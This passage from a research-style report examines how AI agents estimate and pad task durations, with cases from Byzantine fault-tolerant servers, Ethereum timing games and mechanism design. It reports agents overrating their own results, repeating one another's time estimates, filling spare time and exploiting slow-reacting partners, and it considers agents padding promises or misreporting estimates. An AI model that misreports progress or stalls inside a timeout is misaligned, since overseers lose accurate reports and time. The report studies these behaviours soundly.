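An agent can also end on time without having worked the whole time. Among 158 Astra runs with records clear enough to classify, 14 put themselves to sleep after they appeared to have finished. Another 74 went back over earlier work, which may have been useful. Extra time seldom improved the result. The longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but the score rose on only about a quarter of tasks and stayed the same on nearly two thirds. A manager who doubles an agent's slot will therefore often wait longer for work that is no better.

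### Estimating elapsed time afterwards

Agents can estimate how long a finished run took quite well when they have timing information. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how long its runs on 23 tasks had taken, and removed timing information in stages. The answers were almost exact when the agents had a tool that gave the elapsed time. They were still close when the agents had only the ordinary session record, which contains many clues, such as file dates and test durations.

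Then the researchers deleted the timestamps and other clues. Sol's typical error rose from 1.07× to 5.38×, and the errors of Fable and Astra reached about 2.6×. Most of the increase for Sol and Astra came from short exam questions. Without those, the errors were 1.7× for Sol, 1.4× for Astra and 2.0× for Fable. So agents mostly infer the time from their surroundings, and a short run with little output gives them few clues.

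Garikaparthi found the same weakness in older models that had no timestamps. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for answers that had taken 8, but in longer tasks with tools it estimated 30 seconds for runs that had taken ten minutes.

One agent's wrong estimate can spread to others. *your agents are not time aware* includes an analysis of AI Village, a project in which agents from several companies work side by side on computers. After an agent had seen another's estimate of elapsed time, its own came within 2 minutes of that number, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases where it had not seen the other's estimate. In one case, an agent claimed "80+ minutes" of work when 74 had passed. A second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third adopted it. If an overseer asks three agents how long a job took, their answers may therefore all repeat one agent's guess.

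Agents can also be wrong about whether they have finished. When rebuilding programs, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their own results by an average of 20 percentage points. On several runs, Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for programs that passed fewer than half of the tests. An agent that reports "done" based on such a judgement misreports its progress without intending to deceive.

### Noticing that time is passing

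To react to a deadline, an agent has to keep track of time while doing something else. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested this with pairs of agents that negotiated a job offer. Each pair had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Every message used up time at the speed of normal speech, 150 words a minute, and the agents were told this. In one condition, the agents learned only the total time at the start. In the other, they also saw the remaining seconds with every message.

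Agents using GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a version of the model behind ChatGPT, reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) when they knew only the total time, and in 97 of 300 (32%) with the countdown. Their offers were about as generous either way, but the other side was much more likely to accept one with the countdown.

The agents had no clock, but they could have roughly estimated the time from the length of their messages. Their average message of 93 words took about 37 seconds, so a 240-second negotiation allowed six or seven messages. When the researchers instead set a limit of five to nine messages, the same model made a deal at least 98% of the time. So the model could negotiate under a limit when it didn't have to convert words into seconds.

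Further tests compared other ways of presenting the deadline. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Total time only | Instruction to track the time | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

For GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a vague reminder with every message that the deadline was near worked even better than the countdown. This suggests that the agents failed partly because they did not know the time and partly because they needed a prompt to act on it.

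The countdown's effect varies a lot between models. It was statistically significant in five of ten combinations of model and reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal in any condition, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of time. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-8B wrote about 2,500 tokens of hidden reasoning before each message and used up its time after very few turns. Sehgal and colleagues had no human negotiators for comparison, so it's unclear how well people would do without a clock.

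In a pipeline, agents also have to notice when information has gone stale. Suppose the research agent looks up a share price at 08:05 and completes its table at 09:50. It should look up the price again, but it needn't do the same for the radius of the Earth. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces TicToc, a test of such choices. It has 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, each in three versions with a short, medium or long gap before the user's last question. People judged whether the agent should answer from what it already had or use a tool to check again. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases where the judges clearly agreed.

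The researchers tested 18 models. They averaged each model's success rate on cases that needed a new check with its success rate on cases that didn't, so guessing would score 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%.

Timestamps made most models check more often whether or not something had gone stale, so the models were being more cautious in general rather than recognizing what was out of date. They also checked more in longer conversations, as if they were tracking the number of messages rather than the hours elapsed. When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts contained a timestamp. The tested models, which include o3 and Qwen3, are older than those in AgentTime, and newer ones may do better.

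### Why a clock is not enough

The usual explanation for these errors is that a language model has no internal clock. The text it receives does not change while it thinks, and it cannot observe how fast it is running. Garikaparthi gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which may take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 through a provider's service or 20 on a home computer. The same model may therefore take longer on some days than others to do identical work, and some providers sell it at several speeds.

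Models are trained on a great deal of text about how long people take, which may explain some of the long forecasts. But models don't simply repeat human times. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked how long a skilled professional would need, Fable 5's estimates were about four times as long as those it gave for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long.

Fable and Astra could both check the time at any point, but one used it to pace its work and the other mostly did not, so lack of a clock cannot explain the gap between them. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that this pacing may come from training that emphasises instructions about duration, but they had no access to the training, so they could not test this. If they are right, timekeeping could change sharply from one model version to the next.

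The simplest remedy is to take time checks away from the model. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose actions such as refreshing old data or waiting for a job. It chose correctly 99% of the time when it read the elapsed time in its instructions, and 93% when the researchers fed the time directly into its internal calculations. Even so, they recommend ordinary code for simple checks of deadlines and expiry times. A program can attach an expiry time to the share price and block publication after that time, even if the research agent still treats the price as current.

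When the model itself has to decide, the harness can show it the remaining time at each step, as the negotiation study did. This adds little overhead, but it needs testing with the model in use, because the form that worked best for one model helped another only slightly.

Training can improve the skill. In TicToc, fine-tuning small models on part of the data produced large gains in every model tried, while a general reminder to consider the time had little effect. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on tasks with time limits, varying the apparent speed of the machine so that the model could not rely on a fixed rate. When given three quarters of the usual time for competition mathematics problems, the model finished 53% of them in time, compared with 30% for Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size.

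The way Ma and colleagues rewarded their model has a side effect. A late answer earned nothing, and a correct answer in time earned a bonus proportional to

sin(π/2 × *t*/*T*),

where *t* is the time used and *T* the limit. A correct answer at half time thus received 71% of the bonus, and one at the last moment received all of it. This can teach a model to think longer on hard problems, but it also gives it a reason to pad.

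Trained skills may not transfer to other work. Lin and colleagues trained a small model to predict a range for the remaining cost of box-pushing puzzles, and the share of its ranges that contained the true value rose from 10.5% to 47%. When they tested trained models on a different kind of task, the models kept only 17–36% of the reward they had earned on the original one.

### What error a scheduler should assume

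A scheduler that has only an agent's forecast can use the AgentTime results to choose a margin. The calculation below assumes that the ratio of run time to forecast is log-normal (its logarithm follows a bell curve), with the average ratio and typical error that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured. Under this assumption, 59% of Fable's forecasts, 82% of Sol's and 60% of Astra's would be too high. The measured shares were 63%, 83% and 66%, so the fit is reasonable near the middle of the distribution.

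| Chance of finishing in time | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.5 × forecast | 1.6 × forecast | 3.7 × forecast |
| 95% | 5.3 × forecast | 2.4 × forecast | 6.0 × forecast |

Suppose the research agent forecasts at 08:00 that the table will take an hour. To be 90% sure of delivering on time, it should promise the table for about 09:36 if it runs on Sol, or about 11:30 if it runs on Fable. Delivery at 11:30 would leave the analyst only half an hour before the noon post. The agent could instead give two times with a probability for each, so that the analyst can plan for both.

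Agents in long pipelines must be far more reliable, and each agent in a chain of twenty must keep 99.7% of its promises. On the same assumptions, that would require promising roughly 10 to 25 times the forecast time. The true figure could be very different, because the data provide little evidence about such rare delays, but these forecasts are too inaccurate to use for scheduling twenty stages.

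Past run times are a better basis, and using them requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the next run is drawn from the same conditions as the last 19, the chance that it will take longer than all of them is 1 in 20. A scheduler that promises the longest of 19 recorded times will therefore be right about 95% of the time. Reaching 99.7% takes more than 300 runs. The scheduler needs a separate record for each combination of task type, model, harness and provider. In the swap experiment, for example, Fable's median run was 1.7 times as long in Codex as in Claude Code.

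Without a record of past run times or a tested correction for the agent's forecasts, a scheduler should treat a current agent's forecast as uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction, and expect some runs to fall outside that range. It should not rely on the agent to stop at a set time or to warn that it will be late. An outside timer can stop the agent, and regular checks on its output can partly replace the warning.

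## Why do agents pad their promises or use up the time allowed?

An agent whose forecasts can be wrong by a factor of three has good reason to promise a later finish than it expects. Some margin protects the agents that depend on its work. But an agent that loses nothing when its margin wastes time, or that gains from the delay, may add far more margin than the pipeline needs.

### How much margin is reasonable

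Suppose every minute that the research agent is late costs *a*, and every minute that its finished table waits for the promised time costs *b*. Moving the promise one minute later has one of two effects. If the run has already ended, the analyst idles for another minute, at a cost of *b*. If the run is still going, the agent is late by one minute less, which saves *a*. The extra minute is worth adding as long as

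*a* × P(still running) > *b* × P(finished).

The two sides are equal when the chance of having finished is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The best promise is therefore the *a*/(*a* + *b*) quantile of the run time, the time by which that share of runs has finished. With *a* = 9 and *b* = 1, the best promise is the 90th percentile.

The table applies this rule to an agent that has a median run of 8 minutes and is penalized 9 for each minute it is late. One column assumes a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The other uses the long-tailed distribution from the timeout example, in which the fraction of runs still going after *t* minutes is 32/*t*².

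| Cost of an idle minute to the agent | Best quantile | Promise with a bell curve (minutes) | Promise with a long tail (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 90% | 10.6 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 98.9% | 12.6 | 54 |
| 0 | 100% | No limit | No limit |

If each idle minute is a loss of 1 to the whole pipeline but the agent bears only a tenth of it, the best promise for the agent under the long tail is 54 minutes instead of 18. If the agent bears none of the loss, nothing limits the padding, because every later promise makes lateness a little less likely. Designers can use payment rules to try to make the agent bear the rest of the loss.

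The rule assumes that each minute adds the same loss as the one before. This fails at a hard deadline such as the noon post, where a report that arrives at 12:01 may be as useless as one that arrives at 13:00. The loss *b* also shrinks if a delivery message prompts the analyst to start early, though agents that planned around the later time still lose something.

### Separate and shared buffers

Even honest margins add up to a lot of time when every agent includes one. Suppose a chain has ten stages with independent, normally distributed run times, each with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. To finish on time 95% of the time, each stage needs 1.645 × 10, or about 16.4 minutes, beyond its average. The ten margins total about 164 minutes.

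The stages could instead plan on their average times and share one buffer at the end, which has to cover only the variation in the total. Because the variances of independent run times add, the standard deviation of the total is 10 × √10, or about 31.6 minutes, and a buffer of 1.645 × 31.6, or about 52 minutes, gives 95% protection. If each stage takes an hour on average, the pipeline can promise its report in 10 hours 52 minutes instead of 12 hours 44 minutes. The final deadline is about equally safe in both plans if the stages with their own buffers wait for their scheduled starts.

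A shared buffer works only if each stage starts as soon as the previous one ends and the delays are mostly independent. With a correlation of 0.2 between every pair of stages, the shared buffer grows to 87 minutes. If all ten stages always slow down together, it grows to 164 minutes and saves nothing. Agents that share a model provider fall somewhere between these cases.

The main objection to the shared buffer is that somebody has to manage it. Each agent now exceeds its average time in about half of all runs, so a late stage is no longer a sign of failure. If the first stage uses up 30 of the 52 minutes, a manager has to judge whether it was unlucky or careless, and whether the later stages should cut their work short. The plan also depends on agents reporting their averages honestly. An agent that expects blame for exceeding its average will pad it, and the schedule will then include both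 the agent's padding and the shared buffer. Without a capable manager, separate buffers may be better despite the extra time.

### Leaders that stay just inside the timeout

A faulty agent can do damage by using up the time it is allowed. Some services copy their data to several servers to survive Byzantine faults. In many designs, one server acts as leader and proposes the order for carrying out clients' requests, and the others vote on its proposals. If the leader is too slow, the other servers' timeouts expire and they replace it. A faulty leader can delay requests and still keep its position by acting just before each timeout expires.

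Amir, Coan and colleagues (2011), in *Prime*, describe how they ran into this problem. In 2005 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency had a team attack their system, Steward, and one attack slowed it to 20% of the speed it could have reached. The researchers then found they could slow it to about 1%. Even then, Steward met the standard requirements of safety and liveness.

Amir and colleagues went on to attack PBFT, a widely studied protocol by Castro and Liskov. In PBFT, each server keeps a queue of requests that it has forwarded to the leader, but it sets a timeout only on the first request in the queue. When that request goes through, the server restarts the clock. The leader can therefore let through one request per server in each timeout period and hold back the rest. In a test with seven servers and emulated long-distance links, PBFT handled almost 850 updates a second when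 no server was faulty. With a slow leader, it handled fewer than 30 a second when the timeout was 300 milliseconds, and two a second when the timeout was the default five seconds.

The servers cannot solve this by timing every request, because they do not know how fast a correct leader could work. With enough requests waiting, even a correct leader would exceed the limit. *ACE* (2019) explains that a timeout close to the normal network delay also removes correct leaders whenever the network briefly slows down, while a long timeout lets a faulty leader slow the system down to that limit.

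Timeouts that grow after each mistake help a group stop suspecting healthy members, but they also let a slow leader take longer. PBFT doubles its timeout at every change of leader and has no way to shorten it. An attacker can disrupt the network until the timeout is long, stop when a faulty server becomes leader, and let that server use up the time allowed.

In *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults*, Clement, Wong and colleagues (2009) measured how much a small delay can reduce throughput. The table gives the number of requests handled per second when the leader held back each proposal for a fixed time.

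| Protocol | Peak, no faults | 1 ms delay | 10 ms delay | 100 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT | 61,710 | 5,041 | 4,853 | 1,097 |
| Zyzzyva | 65,999 | 27,776 | 5,029 | Crashed |
| Aardvark | 38,667 | 38,542 | 37,340 | 37,903 |

Aardvark is Clement and colleagues' own protocol. Its servers replace a leader that sends no proposal for 40 milliseconds, or whose throughput falls below 90% of the best that recent leaders achieved. After a grace period of five seconds, the required throughput rises by 1% at each checkpoint until even a good leader fails to meet it and is replaced. These regular changes reduce Aardvark's peak throughput only slightly from the 39,771 requests a second it reached without them. Most of the reduction in its peak comes from other protections, such as digital signatures on clients' requests.

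Prime, a protocol designed by Amir and colleagues, gives the leader a small job that takes the same effort however many requests arrive. The servers measure how long messages take to travel between them, work out how quickly a correct leader would respond, and replace a leader that is slower. Under attack, Prime handled about 400 updates a second. A faulty leader can still use up the time the servers allow for network variation. With a tenfold allowance, it could add roughly ten round trips of delay without raising suspicion.

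Settling on a good leader works better in some conditions, and rotating leaders works better in others. *BFTBrain* (2024) compared Prime with HotStuff-2, which rotates its leaders routinely and needs fewer messages. Prime did better when the group was small or the slow leaders were very slow, because rotation kept putting slow servers back in charge. *HotStuff-1* (2024) tested 32 servers with leaders that waited until the end of their turn to propose anything. The delay slowed every protocol except a version of HotStuff-1 that lets a leader make several proposals per turn.

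These defences cover only part of the problem. *FnF-BFT* (2020) reports that Prime and Spinning, another protocol that rotates its leaders, were tested by their designers only against delays, and that other attacks can cut their performance by at least 78%. Ordinary members can also cause delays. *AutoPilot* (2026) examined a protocol with a shortcut that works only if every member votes in time. When as many faulty members as the protocol can tolerate held back their votes by 200 milliseconds, the leader had to wait for the shortcut to time out before going on without them. Under the default settings, latency was 313% higher than with the shortcut turned off.

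A pipeline of AI agents has the same weakness if its only check is a timeout. An agent that could finish in five minutes can deliver after 29 under a 30-minute limit. The defences work for servers because they handle streams of similar requests and can calculate how long each should take. They are harder to copy for AI agents, whose jobs vary much more, so a 29-minute run may be slow on purpose or may just have been a hard task. A manager can compare agents on similar jobs but needs many runs to tell the difference.

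### Timing games in Ethereum

Ethereum is a large real-world case of programs that delay for profit. It is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions kept by many computers called validators. It divides time into 12-second slots. In each slot, one validator, called the proposer, publishes a block of transactions. Four seconds into the slot, a group of other validators, called attesters, votes on the block.

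Under the specification, proposers should publish at the start of the slot, but they can earn more by waiting. Most proposers get ready-made blocks from specialised builders, who bid for the slot through intermediaries called relays, and these bids tend to rise as more transactions come in. Ethereum's developers call deliberate waiting a timing game.

Rasheed M, Desai and Gujar (2026), in *Let Leaders Play Games*, describe the proposer's choice as picking the delay δ that maximises

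(*U* + *v*(δ)) × *M*(δ),

where *U* is the block's expected value at the start of the slot, *v*(δ) is the value gained by waiting, and *M*(δ) is the chance that enough attesters receive the block in time. As an illustration, suppose that a block is worth 100 at the start and gains 3 a second, and that its chance of acceptance is 99.5% after 2.5 seconds and 80% after 3.5. Waiting 2.5 seconds is then worth 107 on average, while waiting 3.5 seconds is worth only 88. Rasheed M and colleagues put the best delay observed in practice at between 2.5 and 3 seconds.

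*Time is Money* (Schwarz-Schilling, Saleh and colleagues, 2023) found that proposers could earn more by delaying their blocks, but were not yet delaying them for that reason. Trackers now routinely monitor delay. beaconcha.in's *MEV Timing Games*, a guide to a site that records block timing, classifies a block as on time if the proposer committed to the winning bid within 1.2 seconds, and as an aggressive timing game if the proposer did so after 2.6 seconds.

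The guide cites an estimate that the best timing raises a validator's yearly return by roughly 1–2%. The forum post *Timing Games* points out that waiting creates no new value, and Rasheed M and colleagues describe it as taking income from the next proposer. Attesters can lose income too. If an attester has not received a late block after four seconds, it votes for the previous block, and it forfeits part of its reward if most of the others received the new one. On test networks, blocks that arrived after 3 to 3.5 seconds lost about 10% of their votes this way.

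Attesters have little reason to punish late proposers. They cannot tell a deliberate delay from a slow network, and they earn their reward by voting with the majority, so they benefit from accepting any block that arrives in time. beaconcha.in warns that slow relays, modest hardware or a remote location can make an innocent proposer take longer than 1.2 seconds. It treats only a consistent pattern of long delays as a reliable sign of intent.

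People disagree about how much harm timing games do. *Is the slot-0 reorg cost fixable?* analyses 21 months of blocks, focusing on the first slot in each group of 32. The network discarded 1.17% of blocks in that slot, compared with 0.16% in the others. The discarded blocks typically appeared 4.4 seconds into the slot, but proposers had built about 62% of them on their own machines instead of getting them through relays. Among the blocks that survived, those from relays appeared only about 190 milliseconds later than the others. The post therefore attributes the problem mostly to slow block-building by a few operators. A commenter replied that timing games may still be part of the cause, because an operator that waits for a relay's bid and then rejects it as too low starts publishing its own block a second late.

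The same analysis recommends moving the vote from four seconds to about three. This would leave less time to wait, but 16% of the surviving first-slot blocks appeared after three seconds and would lose their safety margin. With a vote at two seconds, 61% would lose it.

Rasheed M and colleagues propose competition instead, with a design called 2-Prop in which two proposers publish blocks for the same slot. Attesters sign every valid block that arrives in time and record which came first, and each proposer's share of the reward depends on how fast its block spreads. If the two proposers are equally well connected, neither gains by waiting if the other doesn't. A faster proposer would delay only if the other were so slow that its block was likely to arrive close to the voting deadline. These results come from a mathematical model, not a running network. The researchers rejected the simpler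 idea of giving a proposer's fees to the next proposer, because the first could then publish empty blocks without losing anything.

Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, may give proposers more control over timing because it lets builders send them signed bids without relays. *From PBS to ePBS* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models this change and finds that a proposer can hold back its decision and show early bids to other builders to attract higher ones. Builders that expect this bid less at first, a response economists call a ratchet effect. Their lower bids can reduce both the proposer's income and the chance that the builder with the most valuable block wins. Secure hardware could commit a proposer in advance to rules about when to stop and what to reveal. In simplified test cases, this raised the proposer's income by about 25% compared with an ordinary auction in which the highest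 bidder pays its bid.

Nobody has yet observed how proposers will use this freedom on the main network, where Glamsterdam has no launch date. The Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements* (2026) records that the upgrade's launch on the Hoodi test network, planned for 26 October, was postponed. EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) gives the new test date as 15 December.

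A ratchet could also arise in a pipeline whose scheduler bases deadlines on past run times. If the scheduler promises a time equal to the longest of an agent's last 19 runs, an agent that always finishes quickly gets a shorter slot than one that drags out its work. Aardvark sets each leader's target from the best performance of recent leaders, so a slow leader cannot lower the standard by itself. A scheduler could similarly base an agent's slot on other agents' times for comparable work.

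### Exploiting slow reactions

Language-model agents can take advantage of a delay without being told to. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of Tokyo in which pairs of agents played a continuous version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each second, both agents chose whether to cooperate or defect. They earned 3 each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected, while an agent that defected against a cooperator earned 5.

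When an agent changed strategy, the change took effect and became visible to the other agent only after a fixed delay. The researchers tested delays from 0 to 20 seconds, running ten 60-second games for each delay. The agents ran on GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers told them about the delay and instructed them to maximise their own reward, but did not suggest exploiting the delay. They also assigned every agent the same personality, which was anxious, highly agreeable and not very conscientious.

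In the last 20 seconds of the game, agents cooperated most when there was no delay. Cooperation fell sharply at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20. The drop came from one agent exploiting the other, while mutual defection hardly changed. With a five-second delay, an agent that defects against a cooperator collects the higher reward for at least five seconds before retaliation can take effect. In one game, an agent wrote of its opponent, "They didn't retaliate against my defection, which indicates patience", and chose to defect again.

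Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery to the agents' habit of copying each other's last move. At moderate delays, one defection quickly led to another, but at long delays these chains of retaliation had less time to develop. A simple model reproduced the pattern with players who usually copied the other's last move and otherwise defected with a probability that rose with the delay. The recovery may be partly due to the short games, since a 60-second game allows only about three successive reactions at a 20-second delay. The results also come from only ten games per delay and a single personality.

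The researchers, not the agents, set these delays. The experiment therefore shows that agents may exploit a partner that reacts slowly, but it does not show that they create delays for their own benefit. In a pipeline, an analyst that checks nothing until 10:00 is a partner that reacts slowly.

### Which kinds of padding occur in AI agents

Padding can come from a system's design, from a model's training or from an agent's own strategy, and the evidence for each is different.

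Padding by design is the best-documented explanation. Developers routinely build in margins. For example, one job dispatcher allows twice a worker's estimate plus 30 seconds. Ethereum's late proposers are another example. They are automated, but people set up their software to earn more, so their delays show what operators will do for profit and are weak evidence of what a language model would choose.

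The evidence on training is weaker. The reward that Ma and colleagues used gives a model an incentive to pad, but this doesn't establish that models do pad. GPT-6 Astra filled spare time in some runs, even by sleeping, but it had been told to work for the whole period.

There seems to be no published experiment in which a language-model agent promised a later time than it expected in order to gain slack. The agents in AgentTime mostly gave forecasts that were too long, but they had nothing to gain from this, so error is a better explanation than strategy. Neither AgentTime nor the Tokyo experiment shows what an agent would do if a longer promise made its own work easier.

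The quantile rule suggests a way to test this. Researchers could ask an agent how long it expects a job to take and what time it promises, first when only lateness lowers its score and then when idle time does too. A later promise in the first case would be a reasonable response to the scoring. But if the agent also gave a longer expected time for the same job, it would probably be misreporting its estimate to justify the padding.

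## Can payments and penalties bring out true time estimates?

A scheduler that relies on agents' estimates depends on information that only they have. The research agent has the best idea of how long its table will take, and the analyst knows how urgently it needs the table. Either may gain by misreporting. The research agent can exaggerate the time to get a longer slot or avoid the job, and the analyst may jump the queue by inventing an early deadline. In mechanism design, a branch of economics, researchers look for rules under which each agent does best by telling the truth.

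### Paying the second-lowest time

*Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001) applies this approach to scheduling. In the paper's model, any agent can do any task, but only the agent knows how many minutes each task would take it. The agents report their times to a scheduler, which assigns the tasks and pays for them. Each agent tries to maximise its payment minus the minutes it works. The scheduler wants to minimise the makespan, the time at which the last agent finishes.

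Their simplest rule, MinWork, gives each task to the agent that reports the lowest time and pays it the second-lowest reported time. Suppose agent A needs 30 minutes for a task and agent B needs 50. If both are honest, A gets the task and a payment of 50, for a gain of 20, while B gains nothing. The table shows what happens if one of them lies.

| Lie | Result | Liar's gain | Gain if honest |
|---|---|---|---|
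| A reports 10 or 45 | A still gets the task and 50 | 20 | 20 |
| A reports 60 | B gets the task | 0 | 20 |
| B reports 40 or 70 | A still gets the task | 0 | 0 |
| B reports 20 | B gets 30 for 50 minutes of work | −20 | 0 |

An agent's report affects only whether it gets the task, because the other agent's report sets the price. A wants the task only if the price is above 30, and reporting 30 gets it the task in exactly those cases, whatever B reports.

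To get an honest estimate, the scheduler has to pay 50 for 30 minutes of work. The rule also assumes that the agents have separate interests. If one company owns both, B can report 500 so that A collects 500.

### What truthfulness costs with many tasks

MinWork minimises the total work but can give a very poor makespan. Li (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling*, describes a case in which one agent is slightly faster than the others at every task. Suppose five agents share five tasks, and each task takes the first agent 60 minutes and any other agent 61. MinWork gives all five tasks to the first agent, which finishes after 300 minutes. If each agent took one task, the team would finish in 61 minutes.

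With *n* agents, the makespan under MinWork can be almost *n* times the shortest possible. Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic rule that makes honesty the best policy can guarantee a ratio below *n*, but proved only that none can guarantee less than 2. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács proved the full conjecture in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023). Their result holds even if the scheduler has unlimited computing power, so the loss comes from requiring honesty, not from the difficulty of the calculation.

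Assigning tasks partly by chance can roughly halve the worst-case ratio. Li and Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*, proved that if honesty only has to be an agent's best strategy on average over the random draws, no rule can guarantee a ratio below (*n* + 1)/2. Li also found a rule that achieves this ratio for seven or more agents. With seven agents, this lowers the limit from 7 to 4.

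Li's proof uses an example with one hub agent and several helpers, here six. There are seven one-hour jobs. Only the hub can do the first in a reasonable time. Each of the other six can be done by the hub or by one helper, a different one for each job. The team could finish in an hour if every helper did its own job. But Li showed that for any truthful rule with a finite guarantee, there is another with the same guarantee in which an agent's chance of getting a job depends only on the times reported for that job. The hub and the helper are equally fast at each shared job, so under this second rule the hub gets half of those jobs on average. Its expected workload is 1 + 6/2 = 4 hours.

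These limits describe the worst case, so they can't be used to estimate how much a typical team would lose. They also apply to tasks that can all run at once, so they don't cover pipelines where some tasks must wait for others. Christodoulou and colleagues note that a truthful rule can find the best schedule when agents differ only in overall speed. That might be true of copies of one model running on different hardware, but not of a team in which one agent is better at research and another at writing.

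### Paying after the work is done

Nisan and Ronen found that truthfulness no longer lengthens the schedule if the scheduler can wait to pay until it has observed how long each task took. Under their compensation-and-bonus rule, each agent receives a payment equal to its actual working time, which cancels its costs, plus a bonus equal to the negative of the makespan, calculated from its own actual times and the other agents' reported times. The agent therefore does best when the whole schedule is as short as possible.

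Their example has two agents and three tasks, with these true times in minutes:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 30 | 45 |
| Agent 2 | 100 | 60 | 100 |

In the best schedule, agent 1 does tasks 1 and 3 in 55 minutes and agent 2 does task 2 in 60, so each gets a bonus of −60. If agent 1 claims to need 200 minutes for task 3 to avoid doing it, the scheduler gives the task to agent 2, and agent 1's bonus drops to −100. If agent 1 claims to need only 4 minutes for task 2, it gets all three tasks, takes 85 minutes, and receives a bonus of −85. If it reports honestly but spends 100 minutes on its two tasks, its bonus is −100. Taking 60 minutes instead of 55 would not change its bonus, because agent 2 needs 60 anyway.

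No agent would take part for a negative bonus, so Nisan and Ronen add to each agent's bonus the makespan the team would have had without that agent. Agent 2 alone would need 260 minutes, which raises agent 1's bonus to 260 − 60 = 200. Similarly, agent 2 gets 85 − 60 = 25. These bonuses are large for 115 minutes of work, but however far the scheduler scales them down, honesty is still the best strategy in the model. In practice, a tiny bonus may not outweigh some benefit of delay that the model leaves out.

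This rule requires more of the scheduler than MinWork does. The scheduler must time every task with a clock that the agents cannot alter. It must also check that the work is complete, or an agent that hands in an empty file after five minutes will appear fast. It does not need to determine whether an agent was slow on purpose, since any delay that lengthens the schedule lowers the bonus.

The scheduler must also find the best schedule, because Nisan and Ronen proved that using an approximate one in this rule can make lying profitable again. It can check all 59,049 ways to assign 10 tasks to 3 agents, but with 20 tasks and 20 agents there are about 10²⁶, too many to check. Nisan and Ronen also found a rule that gives agents no reason to lie and comes close to the best schedule in reasonable time, but it works only for a fixed number of agents and task times within known limits.

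### Customers that misstate their urgency

*Mechanism Design for Online Real-Time Scheduling* (Porter, 2004) studies a single processor that can interrupt one job to run another. The agents with private information are the customers who submit the jobs. The scheduler learns about each job only when the customer submits it, and a customer can submit a job late, exaggerate its length, or give a false deadline or value.

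Porter gives an example in which a false deadline pays off under an earlier scheduling algorithm. With his times converted to a day that starts at 08:00, three jobs arrive, each worth an amount proportional to its length:

| Job | Arrives | Length | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:00 | 54 minutes | 08:54 |
| 2 | 08:30 | 4 hours | 13:30 |
| 3 | 12:48 | 12 hours 12 minutes | 01:00 the next day |

If everyone is honest, job 2 starts at 08:54. Job 3 interrupts it at 12:48, six minutes before it would have finished, and job 2 never gets done. But if job 2's owner falsely claims it is due at 12:42, the algorithm has to start it by 08:42. To do so, it interrupts job 1, whose owner loses the result, and job 2 finishes before job 3 arrives.

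Porter's mechanism always runs the job with the highest priority. A job's priority is its declared value plus a credit for the time it has already run. If the job is completed, its owner pays the lowest value it could have declared and still had the job completed. As in MinWork, an owner cannot lower this price by misstating the job's value.

Deadlines need another rule: the scheduler returns a finished job only at its declared deadline. An owner that claims a later deadline than its real one may pay less, but it gets the result too late to use. Claiming an earlier deadline gains nothing and makes the scheduler more likely to abandon the job. Porter proved that submitting the job late or exaggerating its length does not help either.

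The mechanism's guarantee is only slightly weaker than that of the best algorithm for honest customers. When all jobs are worth the same per hour, that algorithm always completes at least a quarter of the value that a scheduler with perfect foresight could, while Porter's mechanism guarantees a fifth. If the most valuable job is worth *k* times as much per hour as the least valuable, the ratio of the perfect scheduler's value to the guaranteed value is (1 + √*k*)² for the algorithm and (1 + √*k*)² + 1 for the mechanism. No deterministic mechanism that never pays its customers can do better. *Efficient Mechanism Design for Online Scheduling* proves a lower bound of 5 on this ratio for truthful deterministic mechanisms, even when all jobs have the same length.

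This ratio does not include the delay caused by holding back finished work. A pipeline that starts each stage when the previous stage's work is delivered would lose the benefit of every early finish. When customers share a goal and have no reason to lie, the rule only wastes time.

### Paying to withdraw

A promise can become a bad deal for one side after both have agreed to it. The agents in Decker and Lesser's GPGP could break such promises freely because they worked for the same team. In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, Sandholm and Lesser (2001) proposed a contract for agents with separate interests, in which either side can withdraw by paying the other a fee set in advance.

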